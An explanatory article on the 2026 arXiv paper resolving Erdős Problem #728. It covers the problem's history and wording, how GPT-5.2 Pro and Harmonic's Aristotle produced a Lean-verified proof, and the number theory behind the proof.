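# The arXiv paper on Erdős Problem #728 and its claim of a first autonomous AI solution

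## What is this paper, and what are the tools it describes?

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), by Nat Sothanaphan, is a short number theory paper that presents a proof produced with two AI systems. In 1975, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and three colleagues asked a question about when one product of factorials divides another. In early January 2026, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, put the question to GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model that OpenAI had released the month before. The model produced an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Barreto gave the argument to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, which turned it into a proof that a computer can check step by step. Sothanaphan then translated the machine-checked proof into mathematics that people can read, and posted it on 12 January on arXiv, a free public archive of research papers.

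GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument in words and formulas that readers have to check for themselves. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The mathematician Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle again on its own proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan's paper translates this simplified Lean proof, not the informal argument, so it is several steps removed from GPT-5.2 Pro's text and is unlikely to show how the model reasoned.

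### Erdős problems and Bloom's website

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. When he died in 1996, nobody had collected them all in one place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the number theorist Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began a list in early 2023 to keep track for himself of which problems were still unsolved. He put it online as erdosproblems.com. Bloom includes any question Erdős posed, alone or with others, so a question from a four-author paper qualifies. The number 728 is the problem's place in Bloom's list.

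Each problem has its own page, with a status label at the top. If the label is OPEN, a line may follow it, such as Bloom's "This is open, and cannot be resolved with a finite computation." The page then gives the problem's statement and notes on what people have proved so far, followed by a small panel where visitors can record that they are working on the problem or think it looks tractable. The panel also shows whether anyone has written the statement in a computer-checkable language.

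The site lists a problem as "open" when its maintainers know of no published solution. Specialists may never have tried the problem, and a solution may exist in a paper that nobody has connected with the list. For example, on Christmas morning 2025 Barreto posted an AI proof for Problem #333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. "Solved" is also imprecise. Bloom wrote in the Lean community's public chat in February 2026 that for many problems it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" when they count as solved, such as when someone has proved a statement for all large numbers and only a finite check remains.

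In August 2025 Bloom added comment threads to the problem pages, and nearly everything in the story of #728 happened in one of them. The threads drew an odd mixture of people. Quanta Magazine describes an exchange from that autumn between a man who worked for a customer service company and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician. Tao thought he had spotted a flaw in the man's argument, then agreed that there was none. The site held nearly 1,000 problems by then and has kept growing. On 17 October 2026, *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a web page that tracks the site's database, showed 1,221 problems, of which 576 counted as resolved.

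### Language models, Lean and Aristotle

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. If a user asks for a proof, the model will write something that looks like one. Somebody still has to check the reasoning, because a wrong argument can be as fluent as a right one.

Lean is a programming language and a *proof assistant*, which checks proofs by computer so that the check doesn't depend on a reader's patience. A person or machine writes a statement and the steps that lead to it, and a small core program accepts the file only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A file that passes is called a *formal proof*.

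Lean requires proof even of steps that mathematicians take for granted. For example, if a car park has 100 spaces and 99 cars, each in a single space, then at least one space is free. To prove this in Lean, the author must show that the set of occupied spaces has at most 99 members, because each car accounts for at most one, and that a set of 99 cannot cover the set of all 100 spaces. Lean's library has ready-made results for each of these steps, but the author must still call on the right ones and show that their conditions hold. The proof for #728 relies on the same kind of step. Of the M + 1 whole numbers from M to 2M, fewer than M + 1 are unsuitable, so at least one is suitable.

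The two styles differ more elsewhere. At one point Sothanaphan needs the fact that a long series of independent trials with μ expected successes yields μ/2 or fewer with probability at most e^(−μ/8). The paper proves this in one sentence by citing "the standard Chernoff inequality", which any probability textbook contains. The table at the end of the paper matches this sentence with four separately named results in the Lean file.

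*Formalization* means writing mathematics in such a language. It can refer to writing either a statement or its proof, which are easy to confuse. A formalized statement proves nothing by itself, so *Erdős problems in the AI era* distinguishes the two. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page in a public collection of formalized statements, is an example of the first. It writes "a!" as "a.factorial" and "for sufficiently small ε" as a precise expression about values just above zero. Once a statement is in this form, Lean can check anyone's attempt to prove or disprove it. Bloom has since used Lean this way in the benchmark that he and Adamczewski describe in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), where an AI system gets credit for an open problem only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean.

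Writing Lean by hand is slow, and Aristotle does it automatically. According to a Harmonic employee in cod1r's Hacker News thread, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, Aristotle itself relies heavily on language modeling and can use an informal English proof as a guide. If that proof is correct, Aristotle has a good chance of translating it into Lean. The employee said only that they believed this had happened with #728, but Sothanaphan also describes it this way, with the input to Aristotle based on GPT-5.2 Pro's argument.

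A person, the *operator*, had to pick the problem, type the prompts, read the replies and pass the output of one system to the other. Barreto already had some practice at this. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he and his friend Liam Price began giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site in late 2025. An AI researcher later gave each of them a subscription to the paid Pro version.

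### The people

- Paul Erdős posed the question with Graham, Ruzsa and Straus, in a 1975 paper on the prime factors of certain binomial coefficients.
- Thomas Bloom runs the website, and had to decide what the problem's official wording should be.
- Kevin Barreto operated GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle.
- Liam Price, who studied some mathematics at college and left before finishing, worked with Barreto on the Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine credits the pair with #728; Sothanaphan names Barreto alone.
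- Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof, and published the resulting file.
- KoishiChan, a forum participant who goes by that username, searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none.
- Terence Tao took part in the thread, vouched for the AI systems' autonomy, and suggested further ideas and literature for the paper.
- Nat Sothanaphan wrote the paper, with a great deal of help from ChatGPT.
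- Carl Pomerance, a number theorist whose 2015 article uses closely related methods, extended that article in a short note after forum participants asked him about the proof.

### The paper itself

Sothanaphan is the sole author. Quanta Magazine calls him a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on Bloom's site, ahead of Bloom and Tao. He had also published research before. His page on the MaRDI portal, *Nat Sothanaphan*, lists a 2019 paper in *Discrete Mathematics* on a conjecture of Fuglede's and a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Inequalities*. His page in a computer science bibliography, also titled *Nat Sothanaphan*, goes back to a 2016 article in combinatorics and includes a 2018 conference paper on learning in social networks. So he could judge for himself whether a proof of this kind was sound, though neither list suggests that he was a specialist in binomial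 coefficients.

In the theorem, a! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. It states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many triples of whole numbers (a, b, n), with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n, such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and the gap k = a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The paper has six numbered sections. The introduction states the theorem and sketches the method, with plots for the primes 2 and 13. The second section relates the argument to earlier work by Erdős, Pomerance and others. The third reduces the divisibility to one inequality for each prime, the fourth shows that some number satisfies all the inequalities at once, and the brief fifth combines these results. The sixth, unusually for a mathematics paper, is a table that pairs each of the fourteen lemmas with its counterpart in Alexeev's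 Lean file, so a reader who doubts a step can look up the version that Lean verified. Sothanaphan includes Lemma 9, which the written proof doesn't need, only because the Lean file uses it.

Of the three appendices, one tells the story of the proof. Another derives a more general theorem from the argument, uses it to settle two related Erdős problems, #729 and #401, and compares the outcome with Pomerance's note. The last works out sharper numerical constants from a result that ChatGPT derived and drafted and Sothanaphan edited and checked. The table of Lean counterparts stops at Lemma 14, before the appendices. Although the paper's title refers to a Lean proof, the theorems in the appendices have no Lean file, so readers have to rely on Sothanaphan's checking.

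The paper has gone through at least five versions. Version 1 went up on 12 January 2026, with the misprinted date "Jan 10, 2025" on its first page. Sothanaphan's arXiv listing shows that version 2 followed a day later and that the file grew from 12 to 181 kilobytes, most likely because he had added the plots. Version 3, at fourteen pages, followed on 15 January, and two later texts are dated 19 and 27 January. The 19 January text mentions that Pomerance wrote his note after an earlier version was complete, so the comparison with that note must have been added in a revision. That text also runs past sixteen pages, and its third appendix begins roughly where fourteen pages would end, which suggests that the sharper constants were added after version 3. The main theorem did not change between version 3 and the 19 January text, and the abstract changed only in its reference numbers. The listing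 for version 3 gives no journal reference, and there is no sign of a journal version since.

The paper became known for a sentence in its abstract, in which Sothanaphan calls #728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". "Regarded" refers to a consensus among the people in the forum thread, who could have withdrawn it if someone had found an old solution. "Resolved" refers to the mathematics. "Autonomously", as he uses the word, means that no human supplied a mathematical idea, though a human could still write prompts and ask for another attempt. The "AI system" is a combination of two products from two companies, operated by Barreto.

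This is much narrower than "fully AI-generated", which would also cover choosing the problem, agreeing on what Erdős meant by it, searching the literature, and writing the paper. People did the first three, and Sothanaphan wrote the paper with ChatGPT. Tao's description is looser than the abstract's. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* quotes him as saying that the AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on an initial attempt.

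## What did Erdős Problem #728 ask, and why was its wording a difficulty?

Problem #728 comes from *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)* (Erdős, Graham and colleagues, 1975), a paper about which primes divide the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. It closes with "a few random remarks" on divisibility, including a two-line question: if a and b are both greater than εn, and a + b is greater than n + c log n, can n! (a + b − n)! / (a! b!) be a whole number?

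Here ε is a small positive number fixed in advance, so a and b must each be at least a fixed fraction of n. The logarithm is natural and grows very slowly, from about 7 when n is a thousand to about 14 when n is a million. The problem's wording left open how large c should be, whether a single example would count, and whether a and b had an upper limit.

Bloom listed the question in a more definite form. For small C and ε, are there infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both at least εn, such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n? It makes sense to ask for infinitely many examples because a single one is easy to find when n is small, since log n is then small too. For example, a = 9, b = 6 and n = 12 satisfy every condition with C = 1.2 and ε = 1/2. But this version still had no upper limit on a and b, and the word "small" proved very important.

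### What the condition means

The gap k = a + b − n is how far a + b exceeds n. The question is whether a! b! divides n! k!, meaning that n! k! / (a! b!) is a whole number. Since a + b = n + k, the two products come from splitting the same total into two parts in two ways.

If a and b both lie between k and n, the product n! k! is at least as large as a! b!, because splitting the same total less evenly gives a larger product of factorials. The quotient is therefore at least 1, but it is not an integer if a! b! contains more factors of some prime than n! k! does.

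The table below shows this for n = 12 and b = 6, as a runs from 7 to 12.

| a | gap k | 12! / (a! 6!) | 12! k! / (a! 6!) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 132 | 132 |
| 8 | 2 | 16.5 | 33 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.83… | 11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18… | 4.4 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.016… | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.0013… | 1 |

The last column gives the quotient that Problem #728 is about. It is a whole number in every row except a = 10, where the divisor 10! · 6! contains three factors of 5 and 12! · 4! contains only two. The column before it leaves out k!, and only its first row is a whole number, so the factor k! affects whether the quotient is whole.

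### Solutions that are too easy

The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the wording. If a = n, then b = k, so the two splits are the same and the quotient is 1. Taking a = b = n gives n! n! on both sides, with a gap of n. Since n exceeds C log n once n is large, this example answers the listed question with yes for every C without revealing anything about factorials.

One could simply forbid a or b to equal n. The team behind AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves statements in Lean, pointed out a family of solutions that gets round this by letting both numbers go above n. Pick any whole number w ≥ 1, and let P be the product (n + 1)(n + 2)···(n + w + 1), which is the same as (n + w + 1)!/n!. Then take

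a = n + w + 1 and b = P − 1.

The construction chooses b so that b + 1 equals P, where P = a!/n!. Multiplying a! = n! · P by b! = (P − 1)! gives a! b! = n! · P!. The gap is k = a + b − n = P + w, so n! k! = n! (P + w)!. Since P! divides (P + w)!, a! b! divides n! k!. For example, with n = 2 and w = 1, P is 3 · 4 = 12, so a = 4, b = 11 and k = 13, and 4! · 11! divides 2! · 13! with quotient 13. The gap k is far larger than n.

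Requiring a and b to be smaller than n isn't enough either. Let b = n − 1, and let a be a divisor of n. The gap is then a − 1, and the quotient is

n! (a − 1)! / (a! (n − 1)!) = n/a,

which is whole because a divides n. For n = 10 and a = 5, the products are 5! · 9! = 43,545,600 and 10! · 4! = 87,091,200, so the quotient is 2. The row a = 11 in the table is the same trick with the roles of a and b exchanged. For every even n, taking a = n/2 gives a solution with a gap of n/2 − 1, so there are infinitely many of these too, for any ε up to 1/2.

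This family also suggests why the original authors asked for a and b to be at least εn. Without that condition, a could be a divisor of n only slightly larger than C log n, and the trick would produce gaps of the size they were interested in. With the condition, a must be at least a fixed share of n, and so must the gap. This excludes the trick if the authors were thinking only of gaps comparable to log n, but they never wrote down that restriction.

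### The repair

In each of these families, a or b is equal to n, close to n, or above it. The repair is to keep both of them below n by a fixed proportion:

εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n.

This excludes a = n and everything above n. It also excludes b = n − 1 once n is greater than 1/ε, so at most finitely many examples of that kind remain for a given ε. In terms of the two splits, a and b must now each differ from n by at least εn, and moving a single unit across can no longer turn one product into the other.

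Google DeepMind's collection of formalized problems repairs the question differently, by asking for a gap between C log n and C′ log n. The collection includes a comment that the website's version was trivial because nothing kept a + b near n. If b is at least εn and the gap a + b − n is at most C′ log n, then a is at most (1 − ε)n + C′ log n. The logarithm is negligible beside n, so a stays below n by almost the required proportion. A result that puts the gap in this range therefore answers the question under either repair.

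### Why the size of C matters

Even the repaired question is easy if C only has to be small. The reason lies in an older result of Erdős's, that if a! b! divides n! without the extra factor k!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n. *Problem #729*, Open-access mathematical research insights' copy of Bloom's page for a neighbouring question, points out that counting factors of 2 is enough to prove this.

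Each even number up to n contributes one factor of 2 to n!, each multiple of 4 contributes one more, each multiple of 8 another, and so on. Legendre's formula gives the total as n − s(n), where s(n) is the number of ones when n is written in binary. For instance, 12 is 1100 in binary, so 12! contains 12 − 2 = 10 factors of 2.

Now suppose a! b! divides n!. It can't contain more factors of 2 than n! does, so

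(a − s(a)) + (b − s(b)) ≤ n − s(n).

Rearranging gives

a + b ≤ n + s(a) + s(b) − s(n).

Neither a nor b can exceed n, so each has at most log₂ n + 1 binary digits and at most that many ones. Since s(n) is at least 1, a + b ≤ n + 2 log₂ n + 1. In natural logarithms, a + b exceeds n by at most about 2.89 log n + 1.

The table's example with a = 8 and b = 6 illustrates this limit. The product 8! · 6! contains 7 + 4 = 11 factors of 2, one more than 12! has, so the quotient without k! is 16.5. Multiplying by k! = 2! supplies the missing 2 and makes the quotient 33.

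This happens in general. The number k! contributes k − s(k) factors of 2 of its own. Adding them to the right-hand side of the first inequality, and using a + b = n + k, makes all the large terms cancel. What remains is

s(n) + s(k) ≤ s(a) + s(b),

a condition on binary digits that sets no limit of its own on the gap as a multiple of log n. The analogous cancellation happens for every other prime. So once k! is present, the old argument says nothing against a gap of 10 log n or 1,000 log n, and it becomes an interesting question whether such gaps occur.

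### The small-C version was already settled

For small multiples of log n, the factor k! isn't needed at all. In 1968 the Swiss journal *Elemente der Mathematik* printed solutions to a problem of Erdős's, *Aufgabe 557* (*Aufgabe* is German for "exercise" or "problem"). According to Sothanaphan, the solutions show that if k is a sufficiently small multiple of log m, rounded down, then for almost all m

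(m + 1)(m + 2)···(m + k) divides (2m choose m).

The binomial coefficient (2m choose m) is (2m)!/(m! m!), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. A statement holds for "almost all" numbers if the share of numbers up to x for which it holds tends to 1 as x grows. The set of numbers for which it holds is then said to have *asymptotic density 1*.

It takes only a few lines to get from here to Problem #728. Set

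n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k.

Then a + b − n is k, as it should be. The product (m + 1)···(m + k) equals (m + k)!/m!, so dividing the binomial coefficient by it gives

(2m)! / (m! (m + k)!) = n! / (a! b!).

The 1968 result makes this a whole number for almost all m, so a! b! divides n! and therefore n! k!. Since b is exactly n/2 and a exceeds n/2 only by a small multiple of log n, both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for any ε below 1/2 once n is large. If the 1968 result holds with k equal to c log m rounded down, the gap exceeds C log n for every C smaller than c once n is large. There are infinitely many such m, so the answer to the repaired question is yes for small C, and it had been available since 1968.

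Erdős and his colleagues knew this. In their 1975 paper, on the page before the question, they write that (2n)! / (n! (n + c log n)!), with c log n rounded to a whole number, is an integer for all n outside a set of density 0. This is the same statement with different letters. It would be odd for them to ask a question they had just answered, which is a good reason to think they did not mean small c.

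The surrounding text also favours the larger reading. The sentences just before the question ask whether, "to every c", there are examples in which the denominator of n!/(a! b!) has only small prime factors, even though a + b exceeds n + c log n. (Bloom lists that as Problem #729.) The authors suspected that only the small primes limit the gap between a + b and n. This can be tested by ignoring the small primes, as in #729, or by multiplying by k!, which has many small prime factors and might cancel the denominator, as in #728. The second test is only useful for values of c at which n!/(a! b!) can no longer be an integer by itself. This context doesn't prove what Erdős had in mind, but it suggests that he meant large c.

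The limit of "small" is now known fairly precisely. For the family with b = m and a = m + k, the 1968 divisibility holds for almost all m when k is at most c log m, for any fixed c below 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.72. *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, by Pomerance, also obtains this constant. Sothanaphan shows why it can't be larger. The product of k consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of k!, which contains roughly k factors of 2, while (2m choose m) contains exactly s(m) of them. A typical m has ones in about half of its binary places, so s(m) is about half of log₂ m, or 0.72 log m. Above that, the divisibility fails for almost all m. Once C is greater than about 2.89, the question is a new one, because the argument from powers of 2 shows that no choice of a and b works without using the factor k!, except possibly for small n.

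### The theorem, and how the forum chose its reading

The AI systems proved that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, however large or small, the repaired problem has infinitely many solutions with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n (Theorem 1 in Sothanaphan's paper).

For example, if C₁ = 1,000 and C₂ = 1,001, there are still infinitely many triples with a gap between 1,000 log n and 1,001 log n. The triples have the same form as before, with b = n/2 and a = n/2 + k. Both a and b are so close to n/2 that they easily satisfy the limits involving ε and cannot be a variant of the easy solutions.

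The problem's official wording was still vague when Barreto announced a first AI proof on 4 January 2026, and the proof settled only a weaker version. According to Sothanaphan, participants in the forum thread discussed what Erdős could have intended and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. They also agreed on which version should count as the problem, and Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro with that version the next day.

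People settled on the exact question after an AI had already produced a proof, but they did not tailor the question to that proof. They declined to give it full credit and chose a harder version, which fits the 1975 text better than the small-C version does. Bloom's verdict, repeated in Google DeepMind's collection, is still cautious: the theorem "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended."

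Theorem 1 answers the 1975 question, which was only whether gaps beyond c log n can occur. Sothanaphan introduces the problem more broadly, as asking how large the gap can be. He reports Tao's observation that the same proof works for gaps up to exp(c √(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't give the largest possible gap, and Sothanaphan proves no upper limit that would apply to every triple.

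The flawed wording also affects how impressive the solution is. In a post that January, Tao called Erdős's statement of the problem "misformulated" and wrote that people had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months. He thought this helped explain why nobody had published a solution. The question was nearly 51 years old, but mathematicians had had very little time to try the version that the AI systems solved.

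## How were GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle used to reach the proof?

Barreto reached the proof in two rounds between 4 and 6 January 2026, using GPT-5.2 Pro and then Aristotle in each. The first round settled only a weak version of the problem.

The main account of those three days is in the paper's appendix "the story of this proof", where Sothanaphan condenses the forum thread into about a page. The table follows his account.

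| Date | Who acted | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 4 January | Barreto, using GPT-5.2 Pro | One reading of the problem | An informal argument |
| By 4 January | Barreto, using Aristotle | Text based on that argument | A Lean proof, which Barreto announced on 4 January |
| 4–5 January | Forum participants | The announced proof | A verdict of "partial result", and an agreed version of the problem |
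| 5 January | Barreto, using GPT-5.2 Pro | The question whether the argument could be upgraded to the agreed version | A yes, with a new argument |
| 5–6 January | Barreto, using Aristotle | Text based on the new argument | A Lean proof of the agreed version, finished on 6 January |
| 6 January | Alexeev, using Aristotle | That Lean proof | A simpler Lean proof |

Barreto announced the first proof on 4 January, but GPT-5.2 Pro may have written the argument behind it earlier. Sothanaphan doesn't say who ran Aristotle the second time, though he credits Barreto with operating both systems and with producing "the original proofs". He also gives no running times, so we know only that the second round took less than two days.

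It is also unclear whether Barreto worked alone. Quanta Magazine credits Price with part of the GPT-5.2 Pro work but none of the Aristotle work, while Sothanaphan names only Barreto. Sothanaphan's acknowledgements thank three forum participants only by username, and Price could be one of them. Quanta Magazine also writes that the pair had found the solution by 4 January, which omits the second round. Sothanaphan's dates are probably more reliable, because he took part in the forum and wrote within days of the events, but he may not have known who helped Barreto with the prompts.

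### The prompts

The paper includes none of the prompts that led to the proof. Sothanaphan says only that the first request produced an argument, and he summarizes the second in a sentence. He refers readers to the forum thread for how the proof was made, but he links to his own ChatGPT conversations from writing the paper. Readers can therefore follow how the paper was written more closely than how the proof was produced.

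Later interviews describe how Barreto and Price usually worked, but not which of these habits they followed for #728. Quanta Magazine reports that the pair, who gave the models Erdős problems in batches, soon noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if a prompt mentioned that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts in a way that Barreto described as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is."

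The article gives no example of such a prompt. The mildest form would leave out the fact that the problem is open, and a stronger one would present it as a textbook exercise. Neither would give the model a step of the proof, but an exercise could reveal the answer. Erdős and his colleagues asked *whether* certain numbers exist, while an exercise would normally say "prove that they exist". If Barreto wrote it that way, the model only had to find the proof. The answer he supplied would have been a guess, at least for the agreed version, since nobody in the thread knew of a proof.

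To catch mistakes, Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, paste it into a fresh conversation and ask for a check, repeating this until he had something that looked workable. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, says both men use much the same routine with ChatGPT. They feed its solutions back to it, ask it to find the errors, and have it try again until it reports that the proof looks correct.

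Giving this feedback requires no mathematics, because the instruction "Find the errors in this proof" is the same for any proof. Price told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions himself, so in his case he relied on the model's own verdict to decide when to stop. That is a weak test because, as Castelvecchi notes, language models still miss many errors and report some that aren't there.

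If Barreto used the same routine on #728, "GPT-5.2 Pro's argument" refers to the last of several drafts. It may instead have been the model's first attempt. There is no count of the attempts on #728, or of the other problems in the same batch that yielded no result.

### From an argument to a Lean proof

Barreto then gave the argument to Aristotle. At the time, using Aristotle required creating an access key and then running the program from a terminal, according to a user in cod1r's Hacker News thread.

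Participants in the same thread quote parts of Harmonic's technical description of Aristotle, a system with three components. One is a plane geometry solver, which isn't relevant to #728. The other two show how an informal argument can be useful.

The first of these is a search program. A proof in Lean is written as a series of short commands, called *tactics*, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. A neural network then proposes several next tactics and estimates how promising the resulting proof states are. The program explores many branches at once. The network's input includes the current state of the proof, the steps so far and, if the user has supplied one, an informal proof. This is one way GPT-5.2 Pro's argument can be used. It makes the network more likely to propose certain tactics, which Lean then checks independently of the informal argument.

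The second component writes its own informal proofs, breaks them into lemmas (smaller statements that together give the result), translates each lemma into Lean, and revises its work when Lean reports a failure.

Aristotle does more than translate, since it can also supply a missing step or replace a faulty one. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that the argument of 4 January contained minor errors and that Aristotle fixed them automatically. A finished Lean file doesn't show which of the two systems produced a given step, and Sothanaphan sensibly credits the result to the combination.

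GPT-5.2 Pro, like many language models, can also write Lean code. But the Harmonic employee in cod1r's thread said that Aristotle is much better at Lean than general coding assistants because the company trains it heavily on proving theorems. That is a company's view of its own product, but the division of labour makes sense. GPT-5.2 Pro looks for an idea in ordinary mathematical language, where it can skip routine steps, and Aristotle fills those steps in.

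It also helped that Problem #728 is in number theory, which the employee named as one of the fields that Lean's library of existing mathematics covers well. For many research topics, the library lacks even the basic definitions. The problem involves only whole numbers, factorials and logarithms, so Aristotle could start from existing definitions.

Since Sothanaphan says only that the input to Aristotle was "based on" GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, Barreto may have shortened or reworded it first.

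### The verdict on the first proof

In Sothanaphan's account, nobody objected to the first Lean proof itself. Forum participants called it a partial result only because of the interpretation of the problem it addressed.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of a "tightened version" of the problem on 4 January, which appears to conflict with the forum's verdict. The two accounts are consistent if Barreto had started from a statement that already excluded the trivial solutions but still required only a small C. Such a statement would be tighter than the one on Bloom's website but weaker than the one the forum chose.

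### The second request

Sothanaphan writes that on 5 January Barreto "again asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded" to the version that the forum had by then settled on. A commenter in cod1r's thread quotes a forum post that gives a little more detail, without naming its writer. The post is almost certainly Barreto's, since it describes the conversation in the first person and makes the same clarification that Sothanaphan attributes to him.

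According to the post, Barreto asked the model whether it could solve the problem with C "arbitrarily large", where C is the gap k divided by the logarithm. The model replied that its first argument had been "throwing away k!", and repaired the proof.

An argument that omits k! has to show that a! b! divides n! alone, which is often true for small gaps but false for large ones.

For example, take m = 1,000,000 and the usual family of triples, with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. For a gap of more than 10 log n, k must be at least 146. Without k!, the product

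(m + 1)(m + 2)···(m + 146)

would have to divide the binomial coefficient (2m choose m). The product contains 143 factors of 2. The binomial coefficient contains only 7, one for each 1 in the binary form of 1,000,000. A different m of about this size wouldn't help, because the product always contains at least 143 factors of 2 and no number up to a million has more than 19 ones in binary.

With k! back in place, only the product divided by 146! has to divide the binomial coefficient. Since 146! also contains 143 factors of 2, this quotient is odd, and the prime 2 is no longer an obstacle. Other primes might be, so the real proof has to choose m so that none of them is.

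So more careful estimates could not have extended the first-round argument to large C. Extending it required using k!. If the first-round argument really ignored k!, it proved a version of the result that had been in print since 1968.

Aristotle was given GPT-5.2 Pro's second argument and produced a Lean proof of the agreed version on 6 January. The process therefore took at least two requests to GPT-5.2 Pro, with a course correction between them. For comparison, Scientific American reports that Price got the solution to a harder problem, #1196, from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro that spring.

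### Did a person supply the observation about k!?

Around the time of the second proof, some people believed that it relied on a human's mathematical observation. If so, the AI systems would not have solved the problem autonomously in Sothanaphan's sense. Sothanaphan reports that Barreto called this belief a misunderstanding, and he accepts Barreto's word.

Sothanaphan doesn't say what the observation was, but the post in cod1r's thread makes it fairly clear that it was the one about k!. The post's writer says that he and Tao had both noticed this problem in the first argument. The misunderstanding could arise because the model produced an argument that fixed exactly that problem shortly afterwards, so anyone reading along might assume that one of them had told it. The writer denies this: "I did not need to provide that observation."

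I̶t̶ is a believable denial.

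## How does the proof work?

One short lemma in the finished proof handles the repair involving k!. The remaining task is to find a single whole number m that produces enough carries when added to itself in every prime base. Sothanaphan's paper proves that such an m exists without constructing one. It puts an upper limit on how many numbers between M and 2M are unsuitable, and that limit is less than the total, so at least one suitable m remains.

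### From factorials to binomial coefficients

The proof uses only triples of the form

n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k,

the same form that gives the small gaps. For these triples, "a! b! divides n! k!" becomes "(m + k)! m! divides (2m)! k!". The quotient is

(2m)! k! / ((m + k)! m!) = (2m choose m) / (m + k choose k),

because (2m choose m) is (2m)!/(m! m!) and (m + k choose k) is (m + k)!/(m! k!). The task is therefore to find m and k such that (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m). This is Lemma 1 in the paper.

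Three small cases show what can happen.

| m | k | (m + k choose k) | (2m choose m) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 21 | 252 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 56 | 252 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 70 | 4.66… |

With m = 5 and k = 2, the triple is a = 7, b = 5, n = 10. Then 7! · 5! = 604,800 and 10! · 2! = 7,257,600, which is 12 times as large.

One whole number divides another exactly when no prime has a larger exponent in the divisor than in the number being divided. The two failures both break this rule, because 56 = 2³ · 7 has one more factor of 2 than 252 = 2² · 3² · 7, and 15 = 3 · 5 has a factor of 3 while 70 = 2 · 5 · 7 has none. A single prime can rule out a triple, so the proof has to cover every prime.

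### Carries count the factors

Legendre's formula, which gave the factors of 2 in a factorial earlier, works for any prime p. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down. Counting the multiples of p, p², p³ and so on among the numbers from 1 to N gives the exponent of p in N!:

⌊N/p⌋ + ⌊N/p²⌋ + ⌊N/p³⌋ + ···

Applying this to (2m)!/(m! m!) gives the exponent of p in (2m choose m) as a sum with one term for each power p^j:

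⌊2m/p^j⌋ − 2⌊m/p^j⌋.

Each term is either 0 or 1. Let r be the remainder when m is divided by p^j. Doubling m doubles r, so the term is 1 if 2r is at least p^j, and 0 otherwise.

In base p, a number has digits from 0 to p − 1, with place values 1, p, p² and so on, and the remainder r is the number formed by the last j digits of m. If 2r is at least p^j, doubling those digits produces a carry into the next place, just as 7 + 7 = 14 carries a 1 in base 10. So the exponent of p in (2m choose m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p.

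This is Lemma 3 in the paper, a special case of a theorem that Ernst Kummer proved in 1852. Pomerance derives the general theorem the same way in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. Number theorists still use Kummer's theorem to turn questions about divisibility into questions about counting digits, as in *The distribution of greatest common divisors of binomial coefficients* (2026).

For m = 5, Kummer's theorem recovers the whole factorization of 252:

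- In base 2, 5 is 101. Doubling it produces two carries, one from each 1.
- In base 3, 5 is 12. The 2 doubles to 4, which carries, and then 1 + 1 plus the incoming 1 makes 3, which carries again.
- In base 5, 5 is 10, which doubles to 20 without a carry.
- In base 7, 5 is a single digit, and 5 + 5 carries once.

That gives 2² · 3² · 7 = 252. For m = 4, which is 11 in base 3, doubling gives 22 without a carry, so 70 has no factor of 3.

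### What k! cancels

The proof now needs the exponents in the divisor. Since

(m + k choose k) = (m + 1)(m + 2)···(m + k) / k!,

the exponent of p in it is the exponent in the product minus the exponent in k! (Lemma 2 puts the goal in this form). The product may contain a great many factors of p, but k! cancels nearly all of them. Let V be the largest exponent of p in any single one of the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k. By Lemma 4, the exponent of p in (m + k choose k) is at most V.

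This follows from comparing the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k with the numbers 1, ..., k. Multiples of p^j lie p^j apart, so any k consecutive whole numbers contain at most ⌊k/p^j⌋ + 1 of them. The numbers from 1 to k contain exactly ⌊k/p^j⌋. Each power p^j therefore contributes at most one more factor of p to the product than to k!. None of the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k is a multiple of p^j when j is greater than V, so the product has at most V more factors of p than k! has.

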